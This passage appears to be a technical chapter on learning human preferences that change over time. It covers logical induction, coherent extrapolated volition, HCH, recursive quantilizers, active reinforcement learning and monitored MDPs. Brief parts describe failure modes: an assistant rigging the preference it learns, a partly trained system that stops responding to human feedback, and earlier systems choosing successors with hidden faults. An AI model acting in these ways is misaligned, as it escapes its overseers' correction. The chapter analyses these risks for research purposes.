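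The same bound limits the loss from acting early. Choosing the current leader at step t loses at most 2/√t, as judged by the limit preference. If the assistant makes one such choice at every step, its total regret over T steps is at most 4√T. Over 10,000 steps, that is at most 400, or an average of 0.04 per choice.

The assistant can't tell from the judgements alone how fast they converge, so it has to know something about the process that produces them. For example, each round of reflection might move the reader at most half as far as the round before. After a change of 0.3, the later changes can add up to at most 0.15 + 0.075 + … = 0.3. If each round can move her up to 90% as far as the last, the later changes can add up to 2.7. Researchers would have to estimate this ratio from real people, and a ratio that held for ten rounds might not hold in the eleventh.

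### Learning in the limit

In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently studied procedures that may change their answer a finite number of times before settling on the right one. For example, to decide whether a computer program will ever stop, a procedure can output "no", run the program, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct. But Alan Turing had shown that no program can, in every case, output the correct answer and then stop. Someone who sees the answer "no" therefore can't generally tell whether it is final.

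Whether the reader will ever meet an argument that changes her mind is a question of the same form. The assistant can answer "no" until she meets one and "yes" from then on. Its answer will eventually be right, but it may never be able to confirm this.

In 1967 Gold applied the idea to a learner that hears sentences of an unknown language and guesses its grammar after each one. Whether the learner can succeed depends on which languages are possible and what kind of evidence it gets. For a small version of his result, suppose the reader either has a maximum length for reports or would accept any length, and the assistant hears only about lengths she accepts.

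If the assistant always takes the longest report a reader has accepted as her maximum, it will never stop revising its guess for a reader who has no maximum. To be right about that reader, it must at some point conclude that she has none. But a reader whose maximum is the longest report accepted so far could have provided the same evidence, and since she would never accept anything longer, nothing would correct the mistake, so no rule works for both readers. If the assistant also hears about rejected reports, it can solve this problem by assuming that a reader has no maximum until she rejects one.

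### Acting before the process has finished

The assistant has to write reports while the reader's preference is still developing, and the earlier comparison with owning shares suggests how. Leaving aside interest and risk, a share's price before the company declares its dividends is what traders expect those dividends to be worth. If they expected tomorrow's price to be higher on average, they would buy today and push the price up at once.

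Similarly, the assistant should value an option at what it expects the limit to be, given its information I_t:

V_t(a) = E[U*(a) | I_t]

It follows that today's value equals the expected value of tomorrow's estimate:

V_t(a) = E[V_(t+1)(a) | I_t]

V_t can differ from the reader's present judgement, which may be changing in a predictable direction. Suppose she now values a short report at 6 and a thorough one at 5. The assistant has records of similar readers, whose value for short reports stayed at 6. Half of them came to value thorough reports at 9 and half at 4. The expected limit for a thorough report is therefore 6.5, which is higher than 6, so an assistant that serves only her final preference should already write thorough reports. Her answers next month might move the estimate to 8 or to 5 with equal probability, which average 6.5. If the possible estimates averaged 7, the assistant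 should be using 7 now.

The equation also limits how many large changes the assistant should expect in its estimate. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to her settling on thorough reports, the squares of all later changes in that probability add up to at most 0.25 on average. The assistant should therefore expect no more than 25 changes of 0.1 or larger, however long the process lasts, although the equation doesn't determine when they will happen.

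An assistant could satisfy the equation by keeping its estimate at 0.5 whatever the evidence, so the estimates have to be accurate as well as consistent. The learning process also has to be unriggable, meaning the assistant can't steer the estimate through its actions.

### Prices for an unfinished computation

Sometimes developers have all the information they need to find the limit, but not enough time to compute it. Suppose they write a program that simulates the reader's reflection and define her target preference as its output. The code determines the answer, but would take a thousand years to run.

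Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as confident in a statement's consequences as in the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything.

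Logical induction relaxes this requirement by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and a price of $0.70 represents a probability of 0.7. Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements. Traders are programs that respond to the prices with orders to buy and sell. Each must compute its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

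Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It numbers all possible traders and lets trader k join on day k. It runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget b, and a copy stops taking risks that could lose more than its budget.
2. It combines the copies' orders into those of one large trader, multiplying each copy's orders by 2^(−k−b).
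3. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The search in the last step always succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Consider a rule that raises the price of anything the large trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. If the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm looks for prices close enough to these.

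The large trader's total gains are therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings and lose at most 2 dollars from all the other copies together, so its total gains would exceed the 1 dollar that the prices allow.

Every price in such a market converges. The shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), sketches the proof. Suppose the price of "the simulated reader ends up preferring thorough reports" kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high, making at least $0.20 per cycle forever without ever risking more than the price of one share. The market can't be exploited like this,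 so the price can't keep moving this way. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability.

To estimate a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, the assistant can average several prices. Let X be the score between 0 and 1 that the simulated reader finally gives to a thorough report. If the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are $1.00, $0.80, $0.50 and $0.20, the estimate is their average, 0.625. Using more thresholds makes the estimate more precise.

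Over time, these estimates come to follow the rule for share prices. For any series of such quantities that a program can describe quickly, the difference between the inductor's current estimate and the estimate it expects to have later shrinks towards zero. This is guaranteed only in the long run, so the two estimates can be far apart on any particular day.

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no program can calculate, for every provable statement and every threshold below $1, a date after which a logical inductor's price for that statement will stay above the threshold. If a program could, anyone could find out whether a given statement was provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the statement had a proof, the search would find it. If it had none, its price would settle below $1, so for some threshold the price would be too low after the date by which a provable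 statement would have passed it. But no program can decide provability for every statement in theories strong enough to describe computation. The developers therefore can't use a bound like 1/√t to tell when an estimate is good enough.

A price can also converge even if the simulated reader never reaches a final view. If the theorem prover can neither prove nor refute that the reader reaches one, the price of that statement converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. The results about estimated scores apply only to quantities that provably have exactly one value. Developers who define a target as a limit would therefore first have to prove that the limit exists, and steady prices would not prove this.

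Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. It is extremely slow, and users can't make it work on a particular question first. They hope it will help researchers design faster methods, much as Solomonoff's theory of induction, which no computer can carry out exactly, anticipated the practical technique of combining many predictors.

### When the agent's own choices affect the answer

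The simulated reader may respond to the assistant's reports, or to its predictions about her. Suppose she dislikes being predictable, and ends up preferring thorough reports exactly when the assistant gives this a probability below 0.5. Then any confident prediction the assistant makes about whether she will prefer them will be wrong.

Logical inductors handle the belief itself well. For a series of statements like this one, their prices approach $0.50 so closely that no trader can work out in time whether they will land above or below it. The same happens at any other threshold. But the assistant can't decide which report to write from a stable probability of one half.

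To choose, it would have to compare what the limit would be after a short report with what it would be after a thorough one. If the assistant is itself a fixed program, it will write only one of them, and writing the other is logically impossible, although the assistant may not know this yet. It could try to use a conditional probability:

P(she prefers thorough | it writes short) = P(both) / P(it writes short)

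Suppose the assistant is already 99.9% sure it will write a thorough report. The denominator is then 0.001, so an error of 0.001 in the numerator can move the answer from 0 to 1. The assistant might keep avoiding short reports because of a belief it never tests.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave this problem open. They compare it to asking a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. The mathematician would have given a sensible answer about elliptic curves. Since the proof in 1994, the strict logical answer is that everything follows, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor may have sensible beliefs about an impossible case before it discovers the contradiction, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved that it will.

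Designers can avoid part of the difficulty by making the target independent of what the system does. Armstrong and colleagues try to do this by asking what a process would have learned under a default policy. Proposals that define human values as the limit of a process of reflection do something similar by placing the reflection in a hypothetical setting.

### Idealised people as the standard

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should serve humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The system would predict these wishes instead of waiting for people to form them. It would act where the predictions converge and hold back where they vary widely or conflict. It would require less agreement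 to prevent an action than to bring one about. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to consider how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to people today. He defined this standard but left open how to compute it.

Paul Christiano gave a more exact definition in 2012, in a proposal for *indirect normativity*, which means specifying a procedure for finding the right values instead of specifying the values. The definition starts with a mathematical model of a person's brain, fitted to detailed recordings. It places this model in a simulated environment with enormous computing power and as much time as it needs. The model would eventually output a utility function, which the AI system has to maximise. Nobody runs the simulation, so the system has to estimate the result, much as it might estimate a distant digit of π.

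Because the definition is purely mathematical, the system can't improve its score by changing what real people want. But the definition depends on the quality of the brain model and on what happens to the simulated person. Someone who reflects alone for thousands of years might go insane, or convince herself of something she would now find appalling. The system would also have to act on early guesses about a computation far too large to check.

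Christiano's later question-answering model, HCH, spreads the reflection over many short periods of thought. The name is recursive and stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that gives the answers she would give if she had such a machine herself. Let H be the person's way of answering:

HCH₀ = H working alone

HCH_(n+1) = H with access to HCH_n

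The target is the answer as n grows without limit. To work out which report length would serve her best over ten years, the reader might ask the machine which past reports changed her decisions and what the short ones omitted. Each simulated copy of her can break its question into smaller ones. If she and every copy ask three questions each, ten levels of copies below her make 88,573 people, including her.

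We again need an argument that the limit exists. Suppose the reader passes her own question to the machine and always reverses its answer. If she says "short" when working alone, she says "thorough" with one level of help, "short" with two, and so on forever. A more sensible person would avoid this loop, but longer arguments between copies could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

Iterated amplification is Christiano's training method for approximating HCH in practice. Developers train a model to imitate a person who can consult the current model, give the person access to the new model, and repeat. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) notes that this keeps a human in charge at every stage, which plausibly helps with safety but may limit what the system can do. The system can solve only problems that people know how to break into parts. For safety, the people also have to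 follow restrictions, such as not simulating an open-ended search through huge numbers of hypotheses, and nobody has worked out a complete list of these restrictions.

### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's alternative lets the method of reflection improve as well. It uses quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set instead of taking the single best option. The options are question-answering systems, each of which can answer ordinary questions, propose a trusted set of successors, and propose a way to score those successors.

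1. People supply a first trusted set (formally, a probability distribution over systems) and a first scoring function based on their feedback.
2. A quantilizer selects from the best-scoring fraction, which gives a new distribution of systems.
3. Two systems are drawn independently from the new distribution. One supplies the next scoring function and the other supplies the next trusted set, and the quantilizer selects again.
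4. The process repeats until another round would leave the distribution unchanged. A system drawn from this final distribution answers the real questions.

No system scores itself. The first round applies human feedback literally, so a correction always affects what follows. Later systems may interpret feedback more intelligently. If the reader keeps marking reports "too long", a later system might infer from her comments that she objects to padding. For practical use, Demski adds a step from iterated amplification, in which a faster model learns to imitate the selected distribution after each round.

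An earlier version, in *Learning Normativity*, also defined its target as a distribution that further selection would leave unchanged. Many distributions have this property, including useless and dangerous ones, so the result depends on where the process starts. Mixing two starting points can produce results that neither gives alone. Similarly, two tosses of a coin never differ if it always lands heads or always lands tails, but two tosses of a fair coin differ half the time. Harmful systems in the first generation could also choose successors with hidden faults and then disappear, leaving nothing at the end for people to penalise. In response, the revised version includes examples of good and bad reasoning in the feedback that shapes the first selection.

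Demski finds serious defects in the revised version too:

- **Risk accumulates.** If one system in a million in the trusted set is catastrophic, choosing from the best 1% raises the risk to at most 1 in 10,000. If nothing else improves, a second round raises this limit to 1 in 100, and after a third it no longer excludes anything.
- **Errors spread.** A bad scoring function selects bad systems, which then supply scoring functions and trusted sets of their own. Nothing in the procedure automatically corrects this, so each round has to be better than the one before.
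- **Other values can be just as stable.** Suppose that among a million candidates, one has the intended values and 100 have different, internally consistent ones that would be disastrous. Selecting strongly enough to find the one good candidate gives a risk limit of 100 in place of a probability, so the limit is useless.
- **The rounds need not fit together.** Each round rebuilds its idea of good reasoning from the previous round's principles. Demski sees no guarantee that the rounds, taken together, would refuse a series of bets that is certain to lose. Logical induction does offer a guarantee of this kind, because it judges the whole sequence of prices.

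Adding feedback during training creates another danger, because a partly improved system may assign such a high probability to people being mistaken that it stops responding to their feedback.

In a comment below the essay, Demski suggests choosing successors only from systems similar to the current one, and stopping if a round brings no improvement. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 in the first round and also halved with each round, the total risk would be no more than 1 in 5,000 over any number of rounds. But the systems would estimate this risk, so one bad estimate could undo the protection. Similarity is also hard to define. A system could give nearly the same answers as its predecessor and differ only in preferring a successor with the opposite goal.

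Another commenter doubts that developers need anything so ambitious. They could train a system to return to a safe default outside a list of approved situations, then extend the list as they learned more. Even training that interprets feedback too simply might produce a system that understands instructions well. Demski replies that any fixed interpretation of feedback will eventually fail. The assumption of noisy rationality, for example, fails wherever a person makes mistakes more often than good choices. The commenter agrees that a fixed interpretation would fail in a sufficiently powerful system, but expects developers to notice the problem and repair it along the way. They therefore disagree mostly about whether people will still be able to correct the system when the method stops working.

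| Proposal | Who or what reflects | What counts as the result | What could prevent a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | predicted, better-informed versions of everyone | wishes on which the predictions agree | too little agreement, or wrong predictions |
| Indirect normativity | a simulated person with vast resources | the utility function she finally writes down | a poor brain model, or reflection that goes wrong |
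| HCH | a growing tree of copies of one person | the answer as the tree gets deeper | answers that never settle, or problems people can't break down |
| Recursive quantilizers | successive question-answering systems | a distribution that further selection doesn't change | accumulating risk, or stable but wrong values |

### When the order of reflection matters

All of these proposals assume that reflection would lead a person to one particular set of preferences. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that a person has many possible idealised selves. Which one she becomes may depend on the order in which she encounters arguments and experiences, and her present attitudes might not determine which order is correct.

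Suppose the reader values short reports at 5.5 and thorough ones at 6. An argument about her limited time moves her value for thorough reports halfway towards 2. An argument about what short reports leave out moves it halfway towards 10. If she hears the argument about time first, her value goes from 6 to 4 and then to 7, so she prefers thorough reports. In the other order, it goes from 6 to 8 and then to 5, so she prefers short ones. If she keeps hearing the two arguments in turn, her value approaches a cycle between about 4.7 and 7.3, so her preference never settles and depends on which argument she heard last.

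One reply is that such effects are mistakes an ideal reasoner wouldn't make. This is plausible for factual questions. Someone who follows Bayes' rule from a fixed starting point reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence arrives in. If the reader simply forgets half of each argument when she hears the next, a better memory would solve her problem. But an experience can also change what she cares about, or which arguments she finds persuasive, and then it isn't clear what would count as correcting a mistake.

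Another reply is to act only on conclusions that every reasonable order of the arguments supports, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of coherence. This helps to rule out bad options, since both versions of the reader may agree that a report with invented sources is worse than either honest one, but it doesn't settle how long her reports should be. Agreement across orders would also be hard to check, since ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders. Averaging over the orders instead would give thorough reports a value of 6 and so favour them slightly, but someone would have to justify the weights and the common scale, as with Pettigrew's average over past and future selves.

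The reader could instead choose the procedure by her present standards. She might reject any process involving exhaustion or flattery, and insist on hearing both arguments together. This removes some of the bad paths, but her idealised selves may disagree about which procedure was best, and asking them to decide raises the same question again. Carlsmith thinks she may have to choose without an idealised self to settle the matter. She can still learn from her possible selves by treating them as advisers and examining their reasons.

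More data and computation can improve a learner's estimate of where reflection ends if every order of reflection ends in the same preferences. If different orders end in different preferences, the learner is in the position of Alice's assistant, and better predictions won't settle which end point it should serve. Assigning probabilities to the end points, as if one of them were the hidden target, would conceal the difference between uncertainty about where reflection ends and uncertainty about which end point to serve.

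Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its AI system Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, does not rely on convergence or define Claude's target as the end point of anyone's reflection. It uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their normal sense, with whatever status the true theory of ethics gives them. Anthropic writes that these words might refer to an objective ethical truth or a privileged basin of human consensus, among other things, and that ethics may instead be indeterminate or vary with culture. The company wants Claude's ethics to stay grounded in values and forms of reflection that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognise and endorse. People can begin to apply that test now, without knowing where reflection would end, although different strands of the tradition may endorse different things.

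## Paying to ask about a preference

A reader who knows exactly how long she wants a report to be still has to spend time saying so. If an assistant asked her before every report, it would nearly always get the length right, but answering might take her more time than the better reports saved. An assistant that never asked might get the length wrong for years.

What the assistant gives up to obtain one answer, in money, time or reward, is the *query cost*. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, build this cost into the learning problem. At each step the agent chooses an action and also decides whether to look at the reward that follows. Looking costs c. The reward counts whether or not the agent looks, just as a bad report wastes the reader's time even if nobody asks her about it. Regret over n steps is therefore

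E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c·Q_t) ]

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, R_t is the reward at step t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to look and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that always picks the best option still has regret if it keeps paying to confirm its choice.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial comparing two treatments. Both are cheap, but having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but the usual learning algorithms have no way to account for that price.

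### What an answer is worth

Suppose option A, a short report, is worth 0.6 to the reader. Option B, a thorough one, is worth either 1 or 0 to her, with equal chance. Without asking, the assistant should write short reports, because 0.6 is more than B's average of 0.5. If it asks first, it can write a thorough report when the answer is 1 and a short one otherwise:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

The answer raises the expected value of a report from 0.6 to 0.8. This gain of 0.2 is its *value of information*. If the assistant will write ten reports, it gains up to 2 from one answer, so it should ask whenever c is below 2.

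Krueger and colleagues' agent can see only the reward of the action it has just taken, so it would have to write a thorough report before it could learn anything about them. That first report would be worth 0.5 on average and the other nine 0.8 each, totaling 7.7 before the query cost. Ten short reports are worth 6, so the answer to the query is worth at most 1.7.

An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does. If B were worth either 0.5 or 0.1, the assistant would write short reports whatever the reader said, so it would have no reason to ask.

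Unreliable answers are worth less. If the reader's answer is right 80% of the time, an answer favouring B raises B's expected value to 0.8, and the gain per report falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If it is right only 60% of the time, an answer favouring B raises B's expected value to 0.6, which ties with A, so a single answer is worth nothing. With two independent answers, however, both favour B in 26% of cases, and B's expected value is then about 0.69. The average gain is 0.26 × 0.09 ≈ 0.024 per report, or 24 over a thousand reports. An assistant that valued each answer on its own would never ask for the first one. Krueger and colleagues give this as the reason why an assistant using greedy calculations stops asking too early.

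### Why agents can't calculate it exactly

To value a question properly, the agent has to consider every series of answers it might get and what it would ask and do after each. With K options that give yes-or-no rewards, it has to track each option's successes and failures, so over n steps there are on the order of n^(2K) possible states of knowledge. That is about 100 million states for two options over 100 steps, and about 10⁴⁸ for six options over 10,000 steps.

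Krueger and colleagues establish the general form of the solution for a fixed preference, in which the agent asks for a while and then never again. A step without a question leaves the agent with the same information and less time to use it, so if asking wasn't worthwhile before that step, it can't be worthwhile afterwards.

They also explain why paying for rewards makes learning harder. Suppose two options differ in value by g. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/g² observations. An ordinary learner sees every reward and loses only g each time it tries the worse option, so learning costs about 1/g in total. A learner that pays for each observation loses about c/g². If it doesn't look, it may lose g on each of the n steps. The hardest gap is the one where these two losses are equal:

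c/g² = g·n, which gives g = (c/n)^(1/3) and a loss of about c^(1/3) · n^(2/3)

With c = 1 and n = 10,000, the loss is on the order of 464, compared with √n = 100 for an ordinary learner.

The usual exploration methods fail here because they never ask. An optimistic learner assumes that everything uncertain is as good as it could be and acts as if it knew this, so it has no reason to pay to see the rewards. Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the real one, so it has no reason to pay either.

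### Shortcuts and their results

The *mind-changing cost heuristic* of Krueger and colleagues compares two estimates. One is m, the number of answers in a row that it would take to raise the second-best option to the level of the best. The other is the loss the agent should expect if it commits to the present leader for good. It keeps asking while

c · m < α · (expected loss from committing now)

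where α is a setting. With c = 2, m = 5 and α = 1, the left side is 10. If committing would lose an expected 0.02 per report, the agent should ask when it has 1,000 reports left to write, since the expected loss is 20, but not when it has 500 or fewer.

In tests over 10,000 steps with query costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative at either cost. But it held up better when the cost changed, while the alternatives sometimes did badly. On a problem with six options, the rule did slightly better than an algorithm that stopped asking questions at a preset time, and its results depended much less on the setting.

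When actions have later consequences, the agent also has to decide what to ask about. Suppose company policy requires every report to start with the same legal notice. The reader may hate the notice, but her opinion of it can't change anything the assistant does. Krueger and colleagues call such steps unavoidable and point out that an agent should never pay to learn about them. They tested two approaches:

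- **Simulation.** The agent considers several values of N, the number of times to ask about each action. It simulates how each would perform in environments drawn from its beliefs, and uses the best.
- **Value of information.** The agent estimates separately how much it would gain from knowing each reward, and asks k · E · VOI / c times, where E is the number of episodes left and k is a setting. If knowing a reward is worth 0.05 per episode, 1,000 episodes are left, c = 10 and k = 1, it asks 5 times.

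The value-of-information approach did better in an environment where most steps were unavoidable. Simulation did better in a chain of ten steps with a reward only at the end. The value-of-information approach earned more reward on the chain, but its query costs outweighed the gain. At the higher query cost, an agent that never asked did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these small tests as a rigorous comparison.

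Schulze and Evans instead search through possible futures by repeatedly drawing a possible world from the agent's beliefs and simulating the agent acting in it, including paying for answers and learning from them. With unlimited simulations, this search would find the best plan. An existing algorithm of this kind did little better than choosing at random, because its simulated agent paid for answers and then mostly ignored them. This made questions look worthless, so the real agent didn't ask any and had nothing to learn from. Schulze and Evans fixed this by letting the simulated agent learn during each simulation. Their version also averages several simulations before ruling out a question.

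They compared it with the mind-changing rule and with a rule of asking about each action the first N times. In the fork tasks below, the agent makes one real choice per episode, and the highest possible total equals the number of episodes. The query cost is 0.5.

| Task | Tree search | Ask the first N times | Mind-changing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Choice after four unavoidable steps, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
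| The same, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Choice at the start of a five-step path, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

Tree search did better on the random problems without asking more questions, so it seems to have asked better ones. It did worse on the longer tasks because it had the same 200,000 simulations to cover far more possible futures. The simple rule also had an advantage, since all the rewards were about equally noisy and one value of N suited them all. We can't conclude much about language models from either result, because no search of this kind could cover all their possible outputs.

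### When seeing the reward depends on something else

The assistant often can't get an answer just by paying a fixed price. The reader may comment only on reports that arrive before ten in the morning, or only while she is working on the project they concern. The assistant can still make an answer more likely, for instance by sending reports at those times.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) models such cases as a *monitored MDP*. This combines an environment, which produces the rewards, with a *monitor*, a separate process that determines at each step whether the agent sees the true reward or a blank. The monitor has its own states and can impose its own penalties. The agent tries to maximise the total of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus these penalties. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which one action, asking,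 always reveals the reward.

In one example, an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It never sees the coin's value, so it never corrects its assumption and takes the small coin forever.

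The 2024 algorithm separates exploring from seeking reward. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and makes the least-tried combination the goal. If N is that combination's count and t is the number of steps so far, the agent heads for the goal whenever log t / N exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 1,000 if it has tried the goal combination fewer than 7 times. By step 1,000,000 that cutoff has risen only to 14, so exploration takes up less and less of the agent's time. The agent learns how to reach each goal from its own movements, which it can always observe. Parisi and colleagues prove that it eventually finds the best policy if it can reach every state from every other state and has some way to observe every reward.

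They tested the algorithm with five kinds of monitor. One showed non-zero rewards half the time at random, and another gave a penalty of 0.2 each time the agent looked. The others required the agent to press a button, find whichever expert was available, or complete a series of penalized actions in the right order. Over 100 runs each, the algorithm was the only method to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs with every monitor. When all rewards were visible and nothing was random, plain optimism was the most efficient method, as expected.

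Some rewards can never be observed. For example, the reader may never comment on reports that her assistant sends straight to clients. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, use a *minimax* rule, under which the agent assumes that a reward it can never see has the lowest value it could have. Suppose one path leads to gold bars and another to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see what it got from the second path. Under this rule, the agent chooses the gold, even if the second path leads to the chest.

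Applied too early, this rule would stop the agent from discovering rewards that are merely hard to see. Their algorithm therefore devotes some episodes to looking for unseen rewards and the rest to earning as much as it can. After m failed attempts to see a reward, it estimates that the chance of seeing it on one attempt is at most

1 − e^(−b/m)

where b depends on how confident it has to be. With b = 3, the limit is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest.

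Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound for monitored MDPs on the number of steps in which an agent does noticeably worse than the minimax rule allows. The bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If ρ is 5%, the bound is 20 times what it would be if looking always worked. They also show in a simpler setting that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ.

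The new algorithm did better than the 2024 one on 43 of 48 test problems and equally well on the other 5. In a grid where some squares carried a hidden 10-point penalty, the older algorithm kept visiting them because nothing led it to revise its random initial guesses. Starting it with pessimistic guesses would have solved that problem. When the researchers told the new algorithm in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average in a test where looking succeeded only 5% of the time. Developers often have such knowledge. For example, if they know that the reader never comments after ten, they can tell the assistant so that it doesn't have to find out by experiment.

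### Guessing the answers nobody gave

These algorithms keep a separate record for every state, which is impossible for an assistant that writes text. A neural network can instead estimate unseen rewards from rewards it has seen in similar states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tested this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room with more than 10¹⁸ possible states.

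In one version, the robot could pay 0.2 points per step to see its reward. A robot with a learned reward model soon stopped paying because it could predict the reward. Another robot treated every unseen reward as 0 and kept paying at every step. Watering a dry plant earned 1 point, so the robot counted 0.8 if it paid to see the reward and 0 if it didn't. An assistant can easily make the same mistake by recording the reader's silence as a score of 0, which gives it a reason to seek comments she would rather not make.

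In another version, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It still learned to water plants in both halves, whereas a robot following the minimax rule would have given up on the right half. But when the researchers put cacti in the right half, the robot watered them about as often as ordinary plants there, losing a point each time. The cacti looked different in its input, but nothing it had seen showed that the difference mattered. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced similar errors with unfamiliar plants by making the robot more cautious, but caution also makes the robot do worse when its guess would have been right.

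Reward models for language models also have to estimate most scores from a limited number of comparisons, so the developers' choice of which comparisons to buy matters a great deal.

### Choosing which comparisons to buy

*Active preference learning* selects the comparisons that evaluators see instead of drawing them at random. Suppose the developers have three pairs of reports, and a preliminary model estimates the gap in score between the two reports in each pair:

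| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Range | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.15 |

Many methods pick the pair with the largest margin of error, pair 1, or use a related measure of the model's overall uncertainty. But the reader almost certainly prefers the first report in that pair, so her answer wouldn't change the predicted winner. *Uncertainty sampling* picks the pair closest to a tie, pair 3, although the model's estimate of that gap is already quite precise. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) subtracts the size of the gap from each pair's margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result. This selects pair 2, where the winner is in doubt and more answers are needed to settle it.

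The saving can be large. Suppose ten questions have nothing to do with one another, nine with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. The number of answers needed to identify the winner at a gap g is proportional to

1 / (p(1 − p) · g²), where p = σ(g)

which is about 5 for a gap of 1 and about 400 for a gap of 0.1. Asking about each question until it is settled takes 9 × 5 + 400 ≈ 450 of these units. Asking about all ten equally often until the hardest is settled takes about 4,000, roughly nine times as many.

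Zhao and Jun also give what they believe is the first bound for this problem on how many labels a method needs that depends on the comparisons at hand, rather than on the worst possible set. Their second algorithm, which plans its questions in rounds, identifies the preferred output in every pair with any chosen probability below 1. The main quantity in their bound is

ρ* = min over ways of dividing the questions, of max over pairs, of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

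The quantity ρ* is small when a few questions can settle all the pairs and large when some pairs are nearly tied. A matching lower bound shows that no equally reliable method can do much better on this quantity. If no true gap exceeds 2, ρ* is at most about 1.2 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound, and if no gap exceeds 4, it is at most about 7 times that quantity. The full guarantee also has logarithmic factors and further terms for a warm-up phase.

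The algorithm relies on several strong conditions. The score has to be a weighted sum of known features, and people's choices have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The developers need to know in advance how extreme the choice probabilities can be. The algorithm also asks the same question many times and treats the answers as independent, but a reader who sees the same pair twice in an hour will probably remember her first choice. It also has to ask all the questions from its main phase a second time, because the confidence calculation isn't valid for questions chosen in response to earlier answers.

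The simpler greedy rule has no such guarantee, but Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed language model and requested labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained with random selection or four other active methods. They used these reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Judged by two larger reward models, the greedy rule's picks did better on average than those of all five other methods, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

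Identifying every winner is not always the best way to serve the reader. The question with a gap of 0.1 used nearly 90% of the answers, but a wrong choice there makes each report only 0.1 worse for her. If she asks for that kind of report twice a year, her answers would be more useful on other questions. A value-of-information rule would multiply the chance of a wrong choice by the loss per report and the number of reports affected, and would leave some near-ties unsettled.

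### When random selection does better

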